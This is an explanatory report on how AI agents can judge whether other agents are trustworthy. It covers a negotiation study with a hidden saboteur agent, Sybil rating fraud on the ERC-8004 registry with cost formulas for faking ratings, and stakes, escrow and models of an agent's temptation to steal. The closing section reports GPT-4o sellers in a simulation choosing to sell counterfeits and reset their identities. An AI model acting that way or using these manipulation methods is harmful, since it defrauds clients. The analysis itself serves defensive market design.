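A good estimate is useful only if the agent acts on it. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested both steps in a negotiation game for language models. Five parties, such as a delivery company and a privacy group, had to agree on the terms of a project. The terms covered five issues with four options each. Each party had a private score for every option and a minimum total it would accept. The parties took turns proposing a complete deal, which needed four of the five votes, counting the proposer's. If no deal had passed after 15 rounds, the game ended without one.

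One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail but acted like an ordinary negotiator. Each game had at least seven deals that met the minimums of all four honest parties, so they could always reach a deal without the saboteur. But a deal failed if more than one party rejected it, so if the saboteur voted against a deal, every honest party had to vote for it.

The same parties played 20 games, and the researchers ran each series ten times. The agents could not see transcripts of earlier games. They carried over only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other parties, which started at 0.5. After every game they updated the scores in one of three ways:

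- With the beta method, the agent counted each party's good and bad acts, such as keeping or breaking a commitment, and ordinary code calculated the score with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
- With the rubric, the agent worked out five prescribed measures, including how often a party's vote had sunk a deal that would otherwise have passed.
- With the free-form method, the agent chose its own criteria.

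The main results come from two models in their reasoning modes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, both of which newer models have since overtaken. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. These figures and the table's 20-game averages are for games with two hard bargainers among the honest parties. Each range covers agents with and without advice on using the scores.

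| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 89.5–95.4% for both models | 89.5–95.4% for both models |
| Rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% |
| Free-form | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% |

The beta method never did badly, though it wasn't the best method for either model. When GPT-5.4 Mini ran without reasoning, the beta method found the saboteur about 90 percent of the time, compared with roughly half for the free-form method. But when Grok ran without reasoning, the beta method did worse than both alternatives.

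A weakness of the free-form method is that agents can disagree about what makes a party trustworthy. When Grok agents had advice on using their scores, the hard bargainers among them gave the saboteur an average of 0.56, while the more flexible negotiators gave it 0.31. Hard bargainers often took constant refusal as a sign of reliability. With the beta method, the agents reported far less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by the others, so the saboteur's score stayed close to 0.5 while the others' scores rose. They may have reported so little bad conduct partly because they were instructed not to count a rejection alone as bad conduct.

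Sarker and colleagues also recalculated the beta scores with other forgetting factors. Averaged over all the models, detection was 86.5 percent with a factor of 0.5, 91.0 percent with 0.9 and 89.8 percent with no forgetting. But the saboteur had the same aim in every game, so this test could not show how much forgetting helps when an agent changes.

### Why knowing was not enough

Some agents received only their scores and a definition of trust. Others also received advice, for instance to accept a tolerable deal that trusted parties supported, to doubt the motives of a proposer with a low score, and to stop trying to win over a party whose vote was already lost. The next table shows how often negotiations ended in agreement when one of the four honest parties was a hard bargainer.

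| Scores | Gemini, no advice | Gemini, advice | Grok, no advice | Grok, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | 45.5% | – |
| All fixed at 0.5 | – | 31.0% | – | 49.0% |
| Random | – | 33.5% | – | 55.5% |
| Beta | 45.0% | 46.0% | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 43.0% | 42.5% | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 48.5% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Without advice, no set of scores produced a statistically significant improvement for either model. With advice, Grok's agreement rate rose by 23 percentage points under both the beta and free-form methods. Grok did much worse when its scores were fixed or random, so the advice alone doesn't explain the gain. Gemini, which made the most accurate assessments, gained at most 16 points, and the advice made no significant difference to its results.

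The improvement also didn't come from better scores. When the researchers gave advised Grok agents the scores that unadvised ones had formed, agreement was still 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than without advice. The effects were smaller when two of the honest parties were hard bargainers. In that case, the best method raised Grok's agreement rate from 41.5 to 53.5 percent, and no method significantly changed Gemini's rate of 47 percent.

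In about 90 percent of Gemini's failed negotiations in the games with two hard bargainers, one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected a deal that every honest party could have accepted. The agents' private reasoning shows that this bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but recognized in only 0.8 percent of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Gemini ignored or overrode its trust scores in at least 74 percent of these decisive rejections, compared with at most 16 percent for Grok.

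Better negotiators may need the scores less. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, both with reasoning, reached agreement in about 95 percent of games without any scores, which left little room for improvement.

Designers can instead build the estimate into the system, so that it takes effect without depending on the model's judgment. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents check one another's messages and keep beta scores with a decay factor, which the system used to route messages away from unreliable agents. When three of five agents gave misleading answers on a test of general knowledge, accuracy was 83 percent with the scores and 33 percent without them. Misleading answers may be easier to catch than a negotiator who pretends to be stubborn, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

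Similarly, the purchasing agent's operator could have ordinary code rank the offers by price plus expected loss, instead of showing the agent that the older cleaner scores 97 percent and hoping it draws the right conclusion.

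## Checking whether other agents' reports can be believed

The older cleaner's score of 97 percent is based on reports about 400 jobs that the purchasing agent did not see. The cleaner's operator could have invented some of the satisfied clients, and a competitor could have invented the client that complained about a padded bill. Either could have used Sybil identities, which are accounts that look independent but belong to one party.

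The best evidence on how common this is among AI agents comes from ERC-8004, because anybody can read every rating in its registry.

### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 is a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It went live on January 29, 2026, and has three registries.

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The owner can transfer the number to somebody else.
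- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality", and can link to a longer report.
- The validation registry holds the results of independent checks, for example by a third party that runs the job again. As of May 2026, nobody had launched it on the three blockchains discussed below.

The standard lets reviewers choose their own labels and scales, and leaves readers to interpret the ratings. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the only rule about who may rate an agent bars its owner and authorized operators. An owner can get around this rule by opening another wallet (a blockchain account).

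An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* was stricter. It limited scores to between 0 and 100, and only clients that the agent had authorized could rate it. Requiring authorization would have kept strangers from filing false complaints. But an agent could have refused to authorize clients it expected to disappoint, and would always have authorized fake clients of its own. The draft warned that such Sybil attacks would still be possible.

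Because there is no official score, websites calculate their own. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes a score that counts only ratings between 0 and 100 with certain labels and gives less weight to wallets with little history.

### Ratings on three blockchains

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 13, 2026.

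| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Suspected Sybils among reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

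Most of the registered agents are placeholders. Even the small share reported to have a service may be an overestimate, because the researchers counted any service listed in an agent's file, whether or not it worked.

The ratings are hard to compare. On Base, some reviewers used the rating field to record revenue in dollars, with values up to 4,971, and all 2,946 ratings labeled "trade" are zero. On Ethereum, ratings labeled "review" mix a five-point scale with a hundred-point one, so a 4 could be good or terrible. An agent that averages these numbers gets a meaningless result, even if every reviewer was honest.

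The researchers counted a rating as having evidence if its linked report named a payment or a task, but nobody checks these claims. On Base, suspected Sybils wrote 92.6 percent of the ratings that claimed a payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The researchers also looked for signs that reviewers on Base had ever paid any agent, and found that only 6.2 percent had made the kind of transfer that agents commonly use for payments.

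To find suspected Sybils, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, and flagged reviewers whose wallets shared a source. This test can flag unrelated people, because a cryptocurrency exchange may be the first source of money for thousands of customers, and the study describes no exclusion for exchanges. It would also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source.

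The test also excludes smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as sources of money, yet in one of the clearest cases, an operator on Base used one to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions.

Other flagged reviewers may not have been trying to deceive anyone. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded from the same source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73 percent of these were a score of 70. That would be an odd way to promote an agent, but a company that tests agents automatically from 20 wallets could leave the same pattern. Where agents also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A buyer should treat the 20 wallets as one reviewer, whatever their owner's motives.

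Such a correction would leave few ratings. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted each agent's reviewers on Ethereum up to June 9, 2026, without removing suspected Sybils. About 95 percent of the 34,019 agents had no reviewers, and only 35 had more than four.

### What it costs to move an average

Suppose a cleaner has 20 ratings that average 80 out of 100, and its operator wants an average of 90. If the operator adds k ratings of 100, the new average is (20 × 80 + 100k)/(20 + k). Setting this equal to 90 gives k = 20. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* gives the general formula, rounded up to a whole number:

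k = n(τ − m)/(v − τ),

where n is the number of existing ratings, m is their average, τ is the target and v is the highest possible rating.

On Base, the median cost of submitting a rating is $0.0027, so the 20 ratings would cost about 5 cents. Most real agents have so few ratings that the attack would cost even less. The median agent on each chain needed one top rating to reach an average of 90, and 68 to 88 percent of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer. By comparison, Base agents with payments that the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70.

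A longer fake record costs only a little more. An operator could buy 400 ratings, as many as the older cleaner has jobs, for $1.08. The beta formula from the previous section doesn't protect against fake ratings either, since 100 invented successes would give a cleaner with no history a score of 101/102, or 99 percent.

These calculations assume that no rating can exceed 100. ERC-8004 allows values up to 10³⁸, so one rating can do the work of many. To move an average from m to τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

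(n + 1)τ − nm.

For the cleaner with 20 ratings, that is 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290, so one rating of 290 has the same effect as 20 ratings of 100.

The same formula works for false complaints. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but good agents would still be more exposed to false complaints than to competitors' false praise. Raising the 20-rating cleaner's average by ten points, to 90, takes 20 fake ratings, because even a rating of 100 is only ten points above the new average. Lowering it by ten points takes only three ratings of zero. If the older cleaner had 400 ratings averaging 97, a competitor could push its average below 90 with 32 zeros, for about 9 cents.

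### Medians, proof of payment and limits per funder

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends replacing the plain average with a median, or with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. One extreme rating then has little effect. But if the cleaner has 20 honest ratings, all of them 80, an attacker can still raise the median to 100 by adding 21 fake ratings of 100, which costs 6 cents.

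Medians and trimmed means also hide how often an agent fails, which is what a buyer most needs to know. Any cleaner that succeeds in more than half of its jobs has a median result of "success". If the purchasing agent trimmed the best and worst 5 percent of the older cleaner's 400 jobs, it would discard the 20 worst, including all 12 that went badly. For records of success and failure, limiting how much each reviewer counts is more useful. It would reduce the influence of reviewers like the one on Base who rated the same agent 1,181 times.

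An attacker can get around a limit per reviewer by opening more wallets. The study proposes a limit per funder instead, which would count all wallets funded from the same source as one reviewer. This would also group together honest clients who bought their cryptocurrency from the same exchange. Checking reviewers' legal identities would tell these clients apart, but it would take away some of their privacy.

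Another option is to accept ratings only from clients that have paid the agent. Suppose a marketplace takes a 5 percent fee, and an operator hires its own cleaner through a Sybil client for $100. The operator gets $95 back, so the fake rating costs $5, almost 2,000 times the median cost on Base. The operator could save money by faking $1 jobs instead, so ratings should count in proportion to the fees paid. The main drawback of this defense is that honest clients pay the same fees.

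Proof of payment works better against false complaints than against false praise. An operator that buys from itself gets most of its money back, but a competitor that buys a job in order to complain about it pays the agent it wants to harm. At $100 a job, the 32 bad ratings would cost the competitor $3,200 and bring the older cleaner $3,040 in income.

A public registry may struggle to verify payments, though. On Base, 669 ratings included a payment identifier, but 668 of those payments went to the same escrow contract, so the payment alone did not show which agent had done the work. A marketplace that runs its own escrow would know which agent had done it.

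### Why some agents have to count for more

These measures make attacks harder, but scoring formulas that treat all accounts alike can offer only limited protection. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied which formulas can resist Sybil identities. According to Traupman's summary, any symmetric system is vulnerable. In a symmetric system, scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom, so relabeling the participants would not change them.

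A symmetric system scores agents only by the pattern of ratings among them, so an attacker can defeat it by copying that pattern. The attacker creates a fake identity, or Sybil, for every participant in the market and has the Sybils rate one another exactly as the real participants did. The copy of the best agent then differs from the original only in name, so any symmetric formula must give both the same score.

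A reputation system can resist Sybils if it gives some participants a special role, for example by starting from agents that the reader of the reports already trusts. Cheng and Friedman showed this for certain asymmetric systems. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements for systems that must withstand the most profitable attacks. The drawback of special roles is that somebody has to choose whom to trust first. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) similarly describes trade-offs between making a reputation system general, making it work without a trusted party and making it resist Sybils.

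The best-known system of this kind is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Each participant divides its trust among those that have served it well, and the system combines these opinions into a single score for each participant. The score is the share of time that an imaginary visitor would spend at that participant. The visitor starts at a vetted participant, moves to one that the first trusts, then to one that the second trusts, and so on. At every step there is some chance, say 20 percent, that the visitor jumps back to a vetted participant.

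Suppose the only vetted agent places 90 percent of its trust in an honest cleaner and 10 percent in a dishonest one, and both cleaners place all their trust in the vetted agent. The honest cleaner then scores 40 percent and the dishonest one 4 percent. If the dishonest cleaner and a Sybil instead trust only each other, visitors who reach either one go back and forth between them until they next jump. The dishonest cleaner's score rises to 10 percent, and the honest cleaner's falls to 34 percent.

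So EigenTrust isn't fully Sybil-proof, even though it is asymmetric, but it does limit the damage. A hundred Sybils would help the dishonest cleaner no more than one does, because visitors can reach them only through the 10 percent of trust that the vetted agent gave the cleaner.

ERC-8004 ratings were not designed for this kind of calculation, and OB-David found that agents rarely rate each other. A newer Ethereum proposal would let agents publish endorsements, which readers could follow from one agent to the next. An agent could also refuse to rely on another, which would override other agents' endorsements in its own decisions.

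### Limiting how much trust can flow

Even a well-founded score doesn't show how much money a buyer could lose if the score is wrong. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a system that measures trust as an amount of money. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller.

Suppose the purchasing agent trusts a broker for $50, and the broker trusts the older cleaner for $30. The purchasing agent can pay the cleaner up to $30 along this path, and more if other paths exist. While a $30 payment is unresolved, nobody else can use the same $30 of trust. What happens next depends on the buyer's report:

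- After a good report, the trust along the path becomes available again, and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth the amount of the payment.
- After a neutral report, or none before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and no new link forms.
- After a bad report, the $30 of trust disappears from every link on the path.

If honest agents have extended a total of $20 in credit to an attacker's accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk at any one time. The attacker can create more fake accounts, or Sybils, and have them extend one another millions in credit, but every payment from an honest buyer to these accounts still has to go through the same $20 of credit from honest agents. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. If buyers had instead spent in proportion to the number of good ratings, 10,000 Sybils would have put 10,000 times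 as much at risk as one.

A malicious buyer can still do damage by routing payments through honest agents and then making false complaints, which use up the trust between those agents. But the buyer first has to earn a link into the honest part of the network by paying honest sellers. If paths are limited to six links, each dollar it pays them lets it destroy at most five dollars of trust between honest agents. The buyer could also leave payments unresolved until the deadline and then repeat them, which would keep everyone else from using that trust. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

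Authorizing a common type of payment, in which the buyer already has a direct link to the seller, costs about 4 to 21 cents. A larger problem is that few agents have such links yet. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tested 100 payments on it. For 44 payments, no set of paths could carry the full amount. Only 50 went through, even with the loosest limits on the number and length of paths. In a denser simulated network, nearly all payments succeeded.

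The system also depends on a set of honest agents to supply the first links. A new seller can buy a link from one of them for a nonrefundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so each Sybil that wants its own link has to pay for it.

For the retailer, the main weakness is that the limit applies to a single moment. If a buyer doesn't notice before the deadline that it has been cheated, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. If the buyer files a good report, the seller can even charge that buyer more next time. AgentValve would therefore limit losses from a cleaner that takes the money and disappears, but not from one that slightly pads every bill.

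### Paying for honest reports

Buyers also need a reason to report what happened. The first draft of the *ERC-8004* standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) mentioned incentives for feedback only as a possible future direction. Honest reports are hard to reward when the truth is unknown. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards honesty by comparing reports from different buyers.

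Suppose half of all cleaners succeed in 95 percent of their jobs and the other half in 60 percent. Two clients have hired the same cleaner. If the first client's job went well, the cleaner is probably one of the better ones, and there is an 81 percent chance that the second client's job went well too. If the first client's job failed, that chance is 64 percent.

Simply paying clients whose reports match would not work. Even after a failure, the first client expects the other to report success, so it would earn more by claiming success itself. Peer prediction instead treats each report as a forecast. Reporting success counts as forecasting an 81 percent chance that the other client reports success, and reporting failure counts as forecasting 64 percent. The client then receives

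M × [1 − (x − q)²],

where M is the maximum payment, q is the forecast, and x is 1 if the other client reports success and 0 if it reports failure. On average this pays most to a client whose forecast matches what it really expects. With M at $1, a client whose job failed can expect 77 cents if it admits this and 74 cents if it claims success.

A difference of 3 cents is enough for a client that has no other reason to lie. But if the cleaner offers $1 for a good report, M would have to be more than about $32. Jurca and Faltings describe an alternative without such payments, in which clients that often return to the market report honestly to protect their reputation for honesty.

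Peer prediction also assumes that the other client is honest. If both clients always report success, each receives 97 cents, while honest clients average 83 cents. Two independent clients would have to agree to do this, but a party that controls both accounts can do it alone. Two client agents running on the same model might also miss the same errors and be rewarded for agreeing. Paying for reports can therefore improve feedback from real clients, but in a market full of Sybil accounts, most of the money would go to whoever controls them.

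The purchasing agent can check the reports itself before it trusts the older cleaner with the merging. It could ask the marketplace for the jobs since the change of model, pick some at random, and confirm that each client is a real business that paid for the work and has no connection to the cleaner's operator. If a fifth of the reports were fake, a random sample of 14 would include at least one fake more than 95 percent of the time. The agent should also check the client that alleged a padded bill in the same way, and ask for the invoice.

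## Setting how much to entrust

Suppose the sample contains no fake clients, and the purchasing agent decides to hire the older cleaner for the merging. It still has to choose how much to entrust to the cleaner at one time. It could pay in advance or on delivery, and send the whole customer file or a tenth of it. A good record is a reason to entrust more, but entrusting more also gives the cleaner more to steal.

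Lenders know this problem as a "bust-out". The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes a version in which a fraudster invents a borrower, opens a credit line and repays on time, sometimes for years, while lenders raise the limit. A lender that checked the repayment history would find it accurate. The fraudster then spends the full amount, disappears and starts again under another invented name. By one industry estimate, this fraud cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, or about $15,000 per case.

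### How temptation can grow with reputation

Gatta and colleagues model this choice for an agent that can abandon its name. The agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a depth (how much recent evidence supports them). Level and depth together determine the agent's volume, the value of the business clients entrust to it each period. An agent gets no business if it has perfect ratings but no depth, or if it has a long record of terrible ratings.

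In each period the agent has two options:

- **Honest service.** The agent earns a fee on its volume and decides how much to spend on quality, which affects its later ratings.
- **Theft.** The agent takes a share of the volume, loses any stake, pays the cost of starting again and continues with a poor reputation.

The value of each option includes all the profits that follow from it. The "temptation function" is the value of theft minus the value of honest service, so the agent steals when this difference is positive.

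A better reputation brings an agent more volume, which makes both stealing and staying honest more valuable. Gatta and colleagues prove that temptation cannot fall as reputation improves if the extra amount the agent could steal now is at least as large as an upper bound on the extra future income from staying honest. This condition leaves out any reputation that survives the theft, so temptation can also grow when the condition isn't met. Growing temptation doesn't mean the agent will steal, since honesty may still be worth more.

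The rule is simpler when reputation changes very slowly. Without a stake, temptation grows with reputation if

θ > f/(1 − δ),

where θ is the share of the volume that the agent can steal, f is its fee rate and δ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees on one dollar of volume.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06 and δ is 0.9. The agent can steal 70 cents of each dollar, while the fees on that dollar are worth 60 cents, so every extra dollar of volume adds 10 cents to the net gain from theft. If the largest possible volume is $1,000 a period, the example's other settings mean that starting again costs $50 and a new name begins with $10 of business, worth about $5 in fees. Starting again therefore sets the agent back about $45. The agent stays honest until the 10 cents per dollar add up to that amount, at a volume of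 about $446, and steals above it. A stake of 10 percent of the volume would raise this threshold to about $1,500, beyond the maximum, even if locking up the money cost the agent 3 percent of the stake each period.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically. The simple rule was accurate when each period's results counted for 0.1 percent of the agent's reputation. It became less accurate as they raised that weight towards 20 percent, with temptation growing with reputation in some ranges and falling in others. Theft was generally profitable over a narrower range of reputations when the stakes were larger or the agents were more patient.

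Theft was generally profitable in fewer cases when the agent had to start again under a new name than when it kept its name and took a bad rating. One more failure hardly punishes an agent with a long record. Under the beta formula, it would lower the older cleaner's score only from 96.8 to 96.5 percent. A marketplace should therefore suspend an account after a proven theft.

### A ceiling on what to entrust

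Suppose an agent handles $1,000 a period for a 5 percent fee, has no costs, and has a discount factor of 0.95. It earns $50 a period, so staying honest is worth 50/(1 − 0.95) = $1,000. If it steals everything, it gets $1,000 immediately plus the value of starting again. So reputation alone won't keep it honest if starting again is worth anything.

Suppose the agent has deposited a $200 stake. Stealing then gains it $800 plus the value of starting again, so honesty is the better choice if starting again is worth less than $200 in present value.

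More generally, let H be the value of staying honest, S the stake, and R the value of starting again after any setup costs. The most that clients should leave within the agent's reach at one time is

H + S − R.

If R is $100, the ceiling is $1,100.

A buyer can easily set this ceiling too high by overestimating H. H depends on the agent's profit, so if computing costs take half of the fee, H is only $500. It also depends on how long the operator expects to stay in business. If the agent has only an even chance of still operating in the next period, δ is at most 0.5 and H is at most $100. The ceiling is then no more than $300, even if starting again is worth nothing. Frequent work raises δ and therefore H, which would be $5,000 if δ were 0.99.

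The formula also assumes that clients always notice a theft. Suppose the agent pads a bill, and clients would catch this one time in 20. Being caught would cost it $1,050, which is $950 in later fees plus the $200 stake, less the $100 that starting again is worth. The expected cost is a twentieth of this, or $52.50, so the agent gains by padding the bill by more than that, even though it would not run off with $1,000.

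Clients need to reduce how much the agent holds at any one time without reducing what it can earn over time. Giving the agent less business doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces both. At $500 a period, the agent could steal half as much, but H would also fall by half.

### Smaller batches and slower limits

One way to do this is to split the job. If clients release the $1,000 in four batches of $250, each only after the agent has returned the previous one, the agent earns the same fees but can never take more than $250. Honesty is then the better choice, even without a stake, as long as starting again is worth less than $750.

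The limit has to cover all of the agent's clients together. If ten clients each risk $250, they risk $2,500 in total, and all ten may be relying on the same $200 stake. Lenders face a similar problem because, according to the Federal Reserve's *How Fraudsters Increase Their Payouts*, fraudsters use the lag between a transaction and the updated balance to spend the same credit line more than once. A marketplace should therefore count each batch against the agent's limit until someone has checked it, much as AgentValve ties up trust while a payment is unresolved.

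Raising limits more slowly for new names also reduces the value of starting again. The table assumes that a new name's limit rises in equal steps to $1,000 a period and that the agent works honestly under its new name. If it planned another theft, starting again could be worth more.

| Periods until a new name reaches $1,000 | Value of starting again | Ceiling with a $200 stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $950 | $250 |
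| 10 | $762 | $438 |
| 50 | $351 | $849 |
| 100 | $189 | $1,011 |

A short probation achieves little, because the limit would have to rise over about 95 periods before clients could safely entrust the agent with $1,000 at once. Honest newcomers would have to wait just as long.

Starting small can also expose a cheat before much is at stake. Watson models two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions and jointly decide how much to risk. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and do more together over time, and it soon becomes clear who is dishonest. Two good partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at first. *One Step at a Time* (2020) cites an experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson in which people played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with a fixed total at stake across the two games. The best division put the larger share in the second game.

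These results concern two partners who keep dealing with each other. In an open market, an agent that loses one client by cheating can look for another under a new name. A patient thief may also behave perfectly until its limit is high enough to make stealing worthwhile, as in a bust-out.

### What escrow leaves exposed

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to hold payments in escrow on a blockchain. The client deposits the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator chosen at the start approves or rejects it. The agent receives the money if the evaluator approves the work, and the client gets a refund if the evaluator rejects it or the deadline passes without a decision.

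This protects the fee, but the fee may be a small part of what the client has at risk. In one of the draft's examples, an agent exchanges one digital currency for another. The fee goes into escrow, but the money to be exchanged goes to the agent. If the agent receives $1,000 to exchange for a $50 fee and disappears, the client recovers only the $50. Rejecting a bad exchange doesn't help either, because the exchanged currency then goes back to the agent. This kind of escrow would not change the ceiling in the worked case.

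Escrow also requires a trustworthy evaluator. The draft has no process for disputes, so a dishonest evaluator can approve bad work or reject good work. The client may be the evaluator, in which case the agent has to consider the client's record. For high-value jobs, Crapis and colleagues suggest choosing evaluators by reputation or requiring them to put up a stake.

The retailer has a further problem because its customer file can be copied. Putting the cleaner's payment in escrow doesn't stop the cleaner from selling a copy. Splitting the file into batches doesn't solve this either. An agent that returns $250 no longer has the money, but a cleaner that returns a batch of customer entries can still have a copy, so it could have the whole file after the last batch. The retailer can reduce this risk by sending only what each task needs. Correcting postcodes, for example, requires addresses but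 not names or bank details.

### What stakes cost honest agents

A stake can cover losses that escrow doesn't, and it reduced deception by the language-model sellers that Lei and colleagues tested. But it also prevents honest agents from using the staked money for anything else.

In the worked case, suppose locking up the $200 costs the agent 1 percent a period. That is $2 a period, or $40 in present value, so honesty is worth $960 instead of $1,000. The stake still makes theft $200 less attractive, so its net effect is $160. If locking up the money costs 4 percent a period, the net effect is $40, and at 5 percent it is zero.

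Gatta and colleagues find a similar threshold in their model. If the cost per period of locking up a dollar is greater than 1 − δ, a larger stake can increase temptation for high-volume agents. When reputation changes very slowly, the added temptation never makes a previously honest agent steal, provided that honest work is still profitable after paying for the stake. They do not analyze what happens if the stake costs more than the fees bring in, but suggest that it could encourage theft.

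Stakes can also lower the quality of service from agents that always serve honestly. A larger stake makes their future business less profitable, so they have less reason to spend money on earning good ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Paying interest on the stake would also reduce its cost. In the same model, agents spend more on quality as their record grows, but less as their ratings improve, because a further improvement brings in less extra business.

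Some honest agents may not be able to afford a stake. *Borrowing Requirements, Credit Access, and Adverse Selection* (Kremer, 2016) studied a Kenyan dairy cooperative that lent farmers money to buy water tanks. The cooperative had required a large down payment or guarantees from other members. When it accepted the tank as security instead, the share of farmers who took a loan rose from 2.4 to 41.9 percent. It repossessed no tanks when farmers could secure 75 percent of the loan with the tank, and 0.7 percent of tanks when they could secure 96 percent. A later version, *Credit Access, Selection, and Incentives in a Market for Asset-Collateralized Loans*, found very little effect on repayment.

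The down payments had evidently kept out many farmers who would have repaid. The comparison with agents is imperfect. The cooperative could take back a tank, while a client may never recover stolen money. But a marketplace could let a new agent build up its stake from its earnings. In the worked case, four periods' fees would cover the $200, as long as clients kept the agent's limit low until then.

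### Letting authority grow with the record

Tomašev and colleagues propose a system of graduated authority that would combine several of these measures. It would cap and oversee agents that have earned little trust, and let those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. An agent with a good enough reputation could get standing permission to use common tools and data for routine tasks that are easy to undo.

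Their rules for high-stakes work are stricter. An agent would get access only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. It might be able to read certain rows of a database but not change them. If it hired a subcontractor, it could pass on only the access the subcontractor needed. An automatic "circuit breaker" would cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly dropped.

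To handle disputes, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent deposit a stake before starting work. The system would treat the work as successful unless the client objected within a set period and deposited a matching amount. If software could not settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who lost their deposit. Requiring a deposit from the client should discourage false complaints, but it would also discourage small but valid ones. If the client discovered a fault after the deadline, the agent's reputation would suffer, but it would keep its stake.

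Gatta and colleagues' model gives a reason to be careful about minimal intervention for agents with the best reputations, since these agents can usually steal the most. A circuit breaker may also trip too late, because an agent can steal everything it has access to before its score changes. The cap on transaction value should therefore depend on what the agent would lose by stealing, which a reputation score doesn't measure. If the older cleaner's operator planned to close the business next month, the cleaner would still score 97 percent, but its cap should be much lower.

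A cap could also depend on tests. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a budget ceiling for each tier of agent, with repeated audits to decide whether an agent keeps its tier. One way to enforce the ceilings is a deposit of computing credits, which the agent would lose if it broke a contract or dropped to a lower tier. An agent that had cheated no one could then lose its deposit for failing an audit. Lowering its budget would protect clients without taking the deposit.

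For the merging, the purchasing agent could put the payment in escrow and send the file in ten batches, checking a sample of each before sending the next. It should first sort the entries by address so that likely duplicates end up in the same batch. It should also remove the bank details and keep the original database out of the cleaner's reach. The ceiling is based on what the cleaner could gain by cheating, but the retailer could lose far more in an accident. The cleaner could destroy the database by mistake, even though it would gain nothing, and neither its reputation nor the fear of losing a stake can rule that out.

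## Spotting agents that manage their own records

Even if all 400 reports on the older cleaner are accurate and come from real clients, they could still mislead the purchasing agent, because the cleaner had some control over what they describe. It could have turned away the messiest files, avoided work that clients might mistake for padding, or taken more care on jobs it expected somebody to inspect. A buyer can look for false entries to detect forged reviews, but that won't reveal a managed record because all its entries are true.

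### What sellers said they would do

Lei and colleagues looked for this kind of conduct in a simulated market where OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, played ten sellers and ten buyers. In each of ten rounds, sellers chose which quality to produce and which to advertise. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers paid for the advertised quality, then discovered the true quality and rated the seller. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller $4, while selling a low-quality product as high-quality (a counterfeit) earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4. Sellers could also drop their ratings and start again.

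In every round, the researchers asked each seller about five weaknesses in the rating system. The table shows how often sellers chose to exploit them, averaged over five runs.

| Weakness | What the seller had to decide | Chose to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Whether to sell low quality if this were the last round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Whether to reset its identity after many bad reviews for fraud | 63% |
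| Early rounds | Whether to sell low quality while buyers knew nothing about it | 43% |
| Differences in order value | Whether to cut prices to gain a high reputation quickly | 23% |
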